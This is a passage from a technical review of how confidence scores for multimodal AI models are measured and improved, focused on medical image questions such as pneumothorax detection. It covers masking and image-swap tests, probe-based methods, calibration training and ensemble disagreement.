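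The requirement has to concern confidence in the original answer, because with the strip covered, the model may reasonably read the altered film as a confident "No". The requirement also applies more easily to "Yes" than to "No". A radiologist can draw a box around a pneumothorax, but the evidence for a healthy lung covers the whole lung, so there is no small region to hide. A swapped film is the better test for an accepted "No", which is the more dangerous answer if it is wrong.

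A score can predict correctness well from the type of question alone. Suppose a hospital asks a model 1,000 questions. Half ask which organ a scan shows, and the model gets 98% right. The other half ask about small pneumothoraces, and it gets 60% right. A score that gives 0.98 to every organ question and 0.60 to every pneumothorax question doesn't use the images. It is still perfectly calibrated, its AUROC is 0.79, and at a 5% error limit the hospital can accept 500 answers with only 10 errors.

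*Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model after RLCR, a training method that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated stated confidence. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.822. But the confidence barely changed when the researchers altered the image.

They measured this response with a test they call Counterfactual Confidence Grounding AUC (CCG-AUC). For each question, they replace the image with a real one that has the same question but a different correct answer. They keep the set $E$ of cases where the model is right about the original and wrong about the replacement. If $c_i$ is the confidence with the original image and $c_i'$ the confidence with the replacement, then

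$$\text{CCG-AUC}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_i']+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_i']\right).$$

A value of 1 means that confidence always falls with the swap, and 0.5 means that it does not respond consistently. The RLCR model scored 0.533. A strict version keeps only the cases where the model gives the same answer to both images, such as "Yes" for a film with a pneumothorax and "Yes" for one without, so a change in the answer's wording cannot explain a drop in confidence. On this version, the RLCR model scored 0.514.

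Because the question stays the same within each pair, a score based only on question type gets exactly 0.5. However, the measure ignores the size of the drop. A drop from 0.97 to 0.96 counts as much as a drop to 0.30, although a threshold of 0.95 would accept the wrong answer at 0.96. The measure also does not test how the score responds to missing evidence, since the replacement image contains evidence for a different answer.

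The objection is right about mixed workloads, where question type is useful information that a hospital should use. It does not hold when all the questions are of one type. Among the 500 pneumothorax questions in the example, every score is 0.60, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the hospital can accept none of the answers. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the text-only MedGemma's probability of "Yes" to detect whether a finding was present. The AUROC was 0.588 over all questions and 0.50 within each finding. The requirement is therefore too strict as a rule for every medical use, but it is sound for deciding which patients' answers to accept when the question is always the same.

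### Hiding the evidence

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered part of the film in 452 cases where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. Placing a black rectangle over the box changed 29.8% of the correct answers from Gemma-4-26B, 33.5% from MedGemma-1.5-4B and 17.5% from Qwen3-VL-32B. They then compared how confident the models had been, before masking, in the correct answers that changed and in those that did not.

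| Model | Confidence where the answer changed | Confidence where it stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3 | 93.5 |

Confidence was lower when the answer depended on the marked region. A hospital that accepted only Qwen's most confident answers would therefore tend to select those that did not depend on it. The Qwen averages come from 57 and 268 answers, and the researchers ran no significance test. They also did not report how far confidence fell under the mask, so the comparison does not directly test the requirement. It does contradict the idea that high confidence shows the model relied on the marked evidence.

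The gap may arise because answers that the model only narrowly prefers flip more easily under any disturbance, including a black rectangle. A rectangle of the same size at a comparable position elsewhere, often the mirror image of the box, changed 13.5% of Qwen's correct answers, not far below the 17.5% for the box itself. Some of the 57 answers were therefore probably fragile rather than dependent on the finding, although a mirrored rectangle can also cover real evidence when a disease affects both lungs.

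A model that keeps its answer when the box is masked may still have used the film. Two radiologists who read 100 of these cases with the box masked changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers, so much of the evidence evidently lay outside the boxes. When two radiologists rated 120 boxes, they judged that only 58 and 47 covered the main location of the finding.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, removed much more of the image. They gave six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58 microscope images of breast tissue and asked them to classify each as malignant or benign and give a confidence from 0 to 100. In another condition, the models saw only a black-and-white map of some of the cell nuclei, without colour, texture or surrounding tissue. Each model judged every case five times per condition.

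Mean accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%, which is worse than always answering "benign" (55.2%). Mean confidence also fell, from 79.8 to 67.6. This met the literal requirement, but the drop was too small, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points with the full image to 18 with the map. Right answers averaged 5.6 points more confidence than wrong ones with the full image but 0.8 points less with the map, so confidence no longer helped to find the errors. The sample is small and the prompt forced a choice between the two diagnoses, but a model that can report a confidence of 50 can still indicate that it is guessing.

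A model's confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can alter images so that confidence scores rank wrong answers above right ones, without changing any answer. This is a worst case, and it gives no estimate of how confidence behaves under ordinary blur or missing evidence.

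### VAUQ: comparing the answer with and without key regions

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds the masking test into the score. The method needs no further training, but it needs access to the model's internals.

1. The model answers the question as usual. The software computes the entropy $H$ of the probabilities at each token and averages it over the answer. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.
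2. The software adds up how much attention the answer's tokens paid to each visual token in the middle and later layers of the network. It takes the visual tokens with the most attention as the key regions.
3. It hides those regions and computes the average entropy of the same answer again, $H_{\text{masked}}$.
4. It combines the two into one uncertainty score, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image:

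$$s=H-\alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}}-H).$$

Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 1. Hiding the key regions of the image raises the first answer's entropy to 0.9, which gives $s=0.2-0.7=-0.5$. It raises the second answer's entropy only to 0.25, which gives $s=0.2-0.05=0.15$. Entropy alone would treat the two answers as equally reliable, but VAUQ ranks the second as more likely to be wrong because it depended so little on the image.

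The benefit is clearest when an image contradicts common knowledge. Park and colleagues used a dataset that pairs ordinary pictures with pictures that defy expectation, with the same question for both. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.832 on the ordinary pictures but 0.484, slightly worse than chance, on the unexpected ones. The image term $H_{\text{masked}}-H$ did better on the unexpected pictures (0.752) than on the ordinary ones (0.609). The combined score worked on both, with 0.836 on the ordinary pictures and 0.704 on the unexpected ones, although the image term alone did better on the unexpected ones.

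Across four models and four datasets of general images, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons with eight other methods. Its largest lead was on this paired dataset with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it scored 0.770 and the next best method scored 0.637. Several other leads were 0.01 or less. The choice of which regions to hide also affected AUROC. On a dataset where people had marked the relevant evidence, hiding the regions with the most attention gave LLaVA an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.786 for hiding the marked evidence and 0.733 for hiding random regions.

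An independent test found a smaller benefit. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran VAUQ on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and obtained 0.80 for poor images, 0.82 for poor questions and 0.76 for mismatches, compared with 0.78, 0.81 and 0.74 for entropy without masking. These differences are within the margin of error for 150 items. Their test also measured performance on a different task, detecting faulty inputs, so it does not contradict the original results. Neither group tested VAUQ on medical images, where a small pneumothorax may receive little of the model's attention and so be left unmasked.

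### DualRead: reading confidence from the model's internal states

Xie and colleagues propose DualRead, which adds a separate confidence estimator to a medical model. They first train the model to answer correctly, then freeze it so its answers cannot change. Other methods, such as VL-Calibration and training with perturbed images, change the model itself.

DualRead feeds the image, the question and the finished answer back through the frozen model and extracts its hidden states, the vectors the model computes at each token. A small network uses the state just before the answer begins to estimate whether the model will get the question right. A second estimator uses the state at the end of the answer. To bring in the image, DualRead averages the vectors of the visual tokens, giving more weight to those that are more similar to the answer's average vector, and uses the result to correct the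 second estimate.

Temperature scaling then calibrates each estimate, and DualRead averages the two as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the estimate before the answer is 0.90 and the one after it is 0.60, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and their average corresponds to a confidence of 0.79. The estimators learn only from whether past answers were right or wrong. They never train on swapped images, so a good CCG-AUC is not simply the result of training on the kind of images used in the test.

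SAPLMA, an older method, predicts correctness from hidden states but has no separate image component.

| Confidence score | AUROC | CCG-AUC | Strict CCG-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of the frozen model | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.822 | 0.533 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.715 | 0.693 |
| DualRead | 0.952 | 0.784 | 0.738 |

Most of the gain comes from reading hidden states, since SAPLMA, which also reads them, achieves much of it. The image component also helps. Adding it to the estimate made after the answer raised the CCG-AUC from 0.686 to 0.760. Results for MedGemma-1.5-4B were similar. DualRead had an AUROC of 0.947 and a CCG-AUC of 0.819, although SAPLMA came within a percentage point on both.

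The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar data. On six other collections of medical questions, DualRead's average AUROC for the Qwen model fell to 0.666, below SAPLMA's 0.697, and its CCG-AUC fell to 0.624. The original Qwen model's stated confidence, before any of this training, had an AUROC of 0.696 and a CCG-AUC of 0.782. The original model's answers were less accurate (45.0% against 49.4%), so the scores are not directly comparable. But they suggest that training the model to answer better damaged a usable confidence signal, which DualRead only partly recovered on unfamiliar data.

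## Confidence scores taken from a single model

DualRead takes its confidence score from the internal states of one frozen model. Other methods read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model whether its answer is true, or ask it to write a confidence beside the answer. These scores take little compute because they need neither a second model nor many repeated answers. They require different levels of access to the model. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can read everything inside it, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet may receive only text.

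### Token probabilities and entropy

On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option labels give a score directly. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, take the log-probability $z_k$ of each label at the point where the answer begins and rescale the values so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software can use the highest probability, the margin between the two highest, or the entropy $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ as the confidence score. Suppose one question gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gets 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. The highest probability is 0.50 for both. The margin is 0.02 for the first question and 0.33 for the second, which suggests more confidence on the second. The entropy is 0.79 for the first and 1.24 for the second, which suggests more confidence on the first, because lower entropy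 means the probability is concentrated on fewer options.

For free text, a common score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$s=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,x)\right),$$

which does not shrink merely because an answer is long. But it can hide the one word that matters. Take the answer "There is a small pneumothorax on the left side" and count each word as a token. If "left" has a probability of 0.5 and the other eight words have 0.99, the score is 0.92, although the choice of side was a coin toss.

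These scores require no extra model runs because the model has already computed the probabilities. They also do not require access to the model's weights, so Dang and colleagues could include GPT-4o in their tests. They cannot be computed when a service returns only text.

A single model's confidence scores typically fail by being high for text that is plausible but wrong. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, averaged 97.6% confidence on pneumothorax questions but got only half of them right. Later training can make this worse. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on text-only models in which token probabilities became less reliable after training on people's preferences between answers.

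### P(True)

With P(True), the model answers first. The software then gives the answer back to the model, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies. A common form of the score is

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{P_{\text{``True''}}}{P_{\text{``True''}}+P_{\text{``False''}}}.$$

This method avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer, since "collapsed right lung" and "right-sided pneumothorax" can both receive a high score. It requires one more query per answer and access to token probabilities.

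P(True) performs poorly on images. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 30,514 questions from seven collections, including medical images and financial charts. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the model, and an ECE between 0.26 and 0.45. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, far from the actual accuracy at those scores. One likely reason is that the model checks its answer using the same visual tokens it used to produce it. If those tokens do not preserve the thin edge of a collapsed lung, the model cannot recover that detail when it checks.

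### Stated confidence

Stated confidence requires only the model's text output, so it works with any model. The user prompts the model for an answer and a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100. In tests by Byun and colleagues, a yes/no answer took about 3 output tokens, and an answer with a stated confidence took about 26. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well raised this to 138.

Models tend to write the same few numbers, which creates ties. If the software can see the probabilities of the possible numbers, it can average over them. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, do this on a scale from 0 to 10:

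$$\mu=\sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(c).$$

A model that gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4 would write 9, but its average is 0.86.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the stated confidence of ten models. Some answer directly, others first reason in text, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also use the image while reasoning. The table gives the ECE of five of these models on university-level questions (MMMU-Pro), factual questions (Visual SimpleQA) and two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams.

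| Model | Reasoning | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | With images | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| o1 | In text | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.466 | 0.580 |

Most of the models were overconfident. Part of the reason o3 had a lower ECE is that it was more accurate, because an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more questions right. But on MathVista, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were almost equally accurate, at 50.0% and 49.9%, and o3's ECE was about half as large. Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning with images may be the cause. However, both models that reason this way come from OpenAI, so other differences in training could also explain it.

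Reading an image seems to increase models' overconfidence. When Xuan and colleagues presented the same mathematics problems as images and as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 on the images and 0.008 on the text. Across all the problems presented both ways, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. The text versions were also easier to solve. o3 was an exception and did slightly better with images.

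These figures measure only calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also measured how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, using 1,179 closed medical questions. The stated confidence of four small open models had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. Warning the models that they would be "punished" for confident errors barely helped. A more elaborate procedure challenged each answer and had a separate language model reassess the confidence. This lowered every model's ECE, but the AUROC still reached only 0.55 to 0.59.

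Du and colleagues suspect that training on medical data harms calibration, because LLaVA-Med had an ECE of 0.44, while two general models had 0.28 and 0.33. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four at 0.26, which gives a reason to doubt that explanation.

### The wrist-fracture study

In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 2,298 wrist radiographs from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture, and asked each model for a diagnosis and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

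The researchers converted each reply into a fracture score: the confidence divided by 100 for a "yes", and 1 minus that value for a "no". The AUROCs were 0.49 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. They measure how well this score separated broken wrists from healthy ones, not whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if it were giving the chance of a fracture instead of its confidence in the answer. The formula behind its figure treats the number as confidence, so a "no" with a 10 becomes a fracture score of 0.90. If the number was the chance of a fracture, the score should have been 0.10. A hospital could make the same mistake if its prompt did not make clear what the number stood for.

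Mean confidence on right and wrong answers is more direct evidence of whether a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Claude averaged 79.0 on right answers and 79.2 on wrong ones, and Gemini averaged 90.0 on both. GPT-4o averaged 56.1 on right answers and 65.4 on wrong ones, but its unusual use of the scale makes these values hard to interpret. The films did contain evidence for the diagnosis, since a conventional image classifier trained on this kind of radiograph reached an AUROC of 0.905. The multimodal models diagnosed only 50 to 55% of the children correctly, so they may have had little information for judging their own answers. Newer models may do better, and a hospital would have to test the one it plans to use.

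### Recalibration and a hallucination signal

Byun and colleagues compared several ways to improve stated confidence on medical images. Averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions was 0.419. The best change to the prompt, which asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each, lowered this to 0.356. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042 but did not change the AUROC, as is the case for any strictly increasing correction.

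The measure they added to improve the ranking is a hallucination score. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, and the score $h$ rises when the meanings of the answers suggest that the image did not determine them. A fitted formula then combines $h$ with the confidence $c$:

$$s=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d).$$

The fitted $b$ was never positive, so a high hallucination score could lower the final score but never raise it. Two answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 can receive different final scores if the model's answers were consistent for one image and varied for the other.

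The addition raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models and both question types. The gain was 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions, where InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.742. About 100 to 200 labelled cases were enough to fit the formula, but each new question requires twenty extra answers.

The hallucination score was less useful on yes/no questions. For these, the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" worked better, raising the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This difference requires almost no extra computation, so a hospital with access to token probabilities should probably try it first for the pneumothorax check.

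Dang and colleagues also combine signals. They found that token probabilities and stated confidence often disagree, so a model may state high confidence in an option to which it assigns a low probability. Their formula combines both scores, how closely they agree, the margin and the entropy, each with a weight fitted on labelled questions. No weight can be negative, so stronger support never lowers the combined score. They report better calibration and error detection than with either score alone.

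### Probes and BICR

DualRead and SAPLMA both use probes, which are small networks that predict correctness from a model's hidden states. If $\mathbf{h}$ is a hidden state and $f$ is the probe, the confidence is $\sigma(f(\mathbf{h}))$. The P(I Know) probe reads the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, while SAPLMA reads states from the finished answer. Probes add little computing time, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually do not provide.

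Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that an ordinary probe cannot tell whether the image shaped the state it reads, because it has never seen what the state looks like without the image. Their method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), supplies that comparison during training. The software runs each training question through the frozen model twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The probe produces a confidence for each, $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_i^{\text{blank}}$. For the $n_+$ questions that the model answered correctly with the real image, training adds the penalty

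$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-(\hat p_i-\hat p_i^{\text{blank}})\bigr).$$

Suppose the required gap $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the confidence with the real image is 0.90. A confidence of 0.85 with the black image gives a penalty of 0.15, and a confidence of 0.60 gives none. Two other terms train the probe to predict correctness and reduce its Brier score. After training, the software needs only the real image.

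The probes were trained on 20,000 everyday questions from the GQA collection. The table gives the results on the 30,514 test questions, averaged over the five models.

| Score | What it reads | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probability of "True" | 0.380 | 0.557 |
| Self-Probing | Confidence stated in a second query | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| SAPLMA | Internal state after the answer | 0.122 | 0.729 |
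| InternalInspector | Internal states from all layers | 0.083 | 0.749 |
| P(I Know) | Internal state before the answer | 0.093 | 0.766 |
| BICR | Internal state before the answer | 0.071 | 0.786 |

Comparing the prompts with the probes on ECE is partly unfair, because only the probes were trained on labelled answers. Applying Platt scaling to the prompts' scores could narrow the gap in ECE, but it could not close the gap in AUROC. BICR and P(I Know) use the same kind of network and differ only in training, so the 0.02 difference between them comes from BICR's extra penalties.

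The pooled AUROC probably overstates how well BICR would work on a single medical question. About 41% of the test questions came from GQA, the source of the training questions, and only 15% were medical. The test also mixes easy and hard collections, so a probe can raise its score by recognising which collection a question comes from. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that on the harder collections, including the medical one, BICR's advantage was clearest in calibration and less consistent in ranking. Even in the pooled results, answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 were wrong 8.7% of the time, so a hospital with a 5% error limit would need a higher threshold.

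It is also uncertain how far BICR measures reliance on the image. A black image is easy to recognise, and a probe could avoid the penalty by giving low confidence whenever it detects one. The researchers call the comparison a proxy. They checked it on questions where the model behaved as if the image made no difference, and BICR had a significantly better Brier score in 31 of 35 comparisons with other methods. Detecting black images is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

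BICR produces its score before the model answers, so a hospital could send a difficult film to a radiologist without waiting for a response. But the score cannot reflect the content of the answer, which is a disadvantage when a long report contains one wrong sentence.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train the model to write more accurate numbers. Many methods use the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is

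$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c=p$. Overstating and understating confidence both raise it.

A single number cannot show whether the model doubts what it saw or what it concluded. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image, reason about it, and state a separate confidence for each step. The final score is the harmonic mean:

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

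If visual confidence is 0.3 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, the combined score is 0.45. This is lower than their ordinary average of 0.6, because sound reasoning cannot make up for a misread image.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. With its weights left out, the reward is

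$$R=y-(\Phi-y)^2-(c_{\text{vis}}-\tilde S)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody had labelled whether the image descriptions were right, so $\tilde S$ stands in for that label. It comes from two measurements. The software hides 80% of the image patches and measures how much the token probabilities of the description change, then computes the description's entropy with the full image. A large change and a low entropy give a high $\tilde S$.

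With this substitute, training can reward high visual confidence in a mistake, because a model may depend heavily on the image and have low entropy even when it mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 12,000 questions and tested it on 13 benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter version, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. The best competing methods, which the researchers reimplemented under the same settings, reached an ECE of 0.167, an AUROC of 0.694 and an accuracy of 70.4%, so separating the two confidences accounts for only part of the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by similar amounts. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, and none is specifically medical. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the smaller model's ECE was still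 0.335.

Senoglu and colleagues train on medical questions. They prepare four versions of each one by combining the original or a black image with the original or altered answer options. The altered options are in a different order and include new wrong answers taken from similar questions. The model answers each version ten times, which gives an estimated accuracy $\hat a$. The loss has four parts:

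$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}}$ pulls confidence towards the estimated accuracy.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ pulls it towards 0.5, to stop the model from stating only extreme values.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ compares two versions $j$ and $k$ of a question and equals $[(\hat c_j-\hat c_k)-(\hat a_j-\hat a_k)]^2$. If a black image lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3 but confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8, it is $(0.1-0.5)^2=0.16$.
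- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

They changed 0.075% of the parameters of MedGemma-4B, using questions from a collection called OmniMedVQA for training.

| Test collection | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
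| MedXpertQA | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

The large gain in ranking appeared on new questions from the collection used for training. On MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions, ranking stayed near chance even though ECE fell by more than two thirds. Qwen2-VL-7B showed the same pattern. Its AUROC reached 0.884 on OmniMedVQA but stayed near chance on MedXpertQA.

ECE on OmniMedVQA was worse after training, perhaps partly because the loss pulls confidence towards 0.5. Without its last two parts, the loss is smallest when confidence is $\lambda\hat a+(1-\lambda)/2$. A version trained on PMC-VQA used $\lambda=0.7$, so an answer that is right 95% of the time would get a confidence of only 0.815. Platt scaling could correct much of this without harming the ranking.

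### Commitment to an answer or its correctness

A model generates its confidence score the same way it generates the answer, by predicting likely next tokens. In ordinary writing, a firm answer often comes with a firm expression of confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A high confidence score may therefore reflect only that the model gave a firm answer.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it wrote beforehand. They replaced parts of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and compared the probabilities of the confidence values before and after. Their measure of difference runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When they replaced the answer, the difference was at most 0.1 in 58 to 72% of cases. After VL-Calibration, that share rose to 78 to 89%, so the model's confidence had become less sensitive to its answer.

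They also hid part or all of the model's response before asking for its confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the response lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. Phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake" had little consistent effect either. In Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence changed by at most 0.02 after 78.5% of these phrases.

Not all of this evidence supports the commitment reading. Confidence need not fall after a hesitation, because a model that writes "let me recheck" and finds nothing wrong has a reason to become more confident. The experiment with hidden responses has a similar problem, because Yang and colleagues average the change in confidence over all questions. A model that read its reasoning perfectly would become more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

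Another of their tests counts against the strongest version of the claim. They wrote pairs of responses that differed in one error and measured how much more confident the model was in the correct one. The average difference was positive on all ten benchmarks, at 0.084 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.065 after VL-Calibration. Errors in the description or the reasoning lowered confidence less than a wrong final answer did, but those responses still ended with the right answer, so there was little reason for confidence in the answer to fall. The drop for wrong final answers is also inconclusive, because a wrong answer contradicted the correct reasoning before it, and the model may have reacted to the contradiction.

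A model's stated confidence can also predict whether its answer is correct even if the model hasn't checked that answer. After VL-Calibration, the AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.76 in these tests, far above chance, which would be hard to explain if stated confidence reflected only the model's commitment to its answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. That would help a hospital decide which kinds of question to defer to a clinician, but it wouldn't show which of two equally difficult images the model had misread.

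The original Qwen model had a CCG-AUC of 0.782 in the image-swap test by Xie and colleagues, which is some evidence that stated confidence can depend on the individual image. A hospital can test its own model for this by pairing films of known diagnosis with right and wrong answers and checking whether the model gives the wrong answers lower confidence.

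## Ensembles, repeated sampling and disagreement

Most of the scores in the previous section come from one model's reading of one film. A hospital can also collect several answers to its pneumothorax question and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The meaning of a disagreement depends on how the hospital obtained the answers.

### Four sources of disagreement

Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, trace two of the methods to research on earlier neural networks. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. A year earlier, Gal and Ghahramani had proposed a method that needed less computation. It used dropout, which randomly switches off units of a network during training. They left dropout on during prediction too, so every run used a slightly different network.

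Separately trained models can reveal epistemic uncertainty, because they tend to agree on familiar cases and diverge where their training gave little guidance. Suppose $K$ models give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over the possible answers, and $\bar p$ is the average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+D.$$

The sum measures the uncertainty within the models, and $D$ measures the disagreement between them. If two models both give "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and $D$ is 0, because both models treat the film as equally ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but $D$ is 0.64, so at least one model has probably learned something wrong.

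Repeated samples from one model estimate a single distribution, so they can't separate ambiguity in the input from gaps in the model's training. An equal mix of "Yes" and "No" answers about a film could come from either. Rewording the question or slightly altering the image tests whether the answer depends on details that should not matter. Some robot controllers do the same with reworded instructions.

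| Source of disagreement | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Errors that the other models do not share | Training or hosting several models |
| Dropout within one model | Doubt about what the model has learned | Several runs and access to the network |
| Repeated samples from one model | How widely the model spreads its probability, whatever the reason | Several runs |
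| Reworded prompts or altered images | Sensitivity to irrelevant details | Several runs and a way to make the variants |

Few hospitals could train several large multimodal models, so in practice an ensemble combines existing models from different developers. Dropout has received less attention for these models, and the comparisons below do not include it.

### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers only works if the software can recognise the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy does this in four steps:

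1. The model answers the same question several times, usually at a temperature of 1, which leaves its token probabilities unchanged.
2. A language model checks each pair of answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other.
3. The software estimates the probability of each group, either from its share of the answers or from the token probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy over the groups, $SE=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$.

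Suppose a model describes the main finding on a film ten times. Seven answers mean "right-sided pneumothorax", two mean "normal lungs" and one means "fluid around the lung". The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)=0.250+0.322+0.230\approx0.80\text{ nats}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Without grouping the answers by meaning, it would also be 2.30 here if each answer were worded differently, even though seven of them agree.

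Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each implies the other. "Right-sided pneumothorax" implies "pneumothorax", but the reverse does not hold, so the two count as completely different answers. Kernel language entropy (KLE) instead links each pair of answers with a strength of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one implies the other, and computes an entropy from the resulting network. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared the two methods on short free-form answers and found an AUROC of 0.81 for KLE and 0.71 for semantic entropy.

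### UMPIRE and FUSE

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, measure how far apart the answers are without a separate language model. They take a vector from the multimodal model's last layer for each of $k$ sampled answers and scale it to length 1. Answers with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of these vectors and $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, the score is

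$$V=\frac{1}{2k}\ln\det(\Phi\Phi^\top+\epsilon I)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

The first term measures the volume the vectors span. For two answers whose vectors form an angle $\theta$, the determinant is close to $\sin^2\theta$, so it is near 0 when the meanings match and near 1 when the vectors are at right angles. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite.

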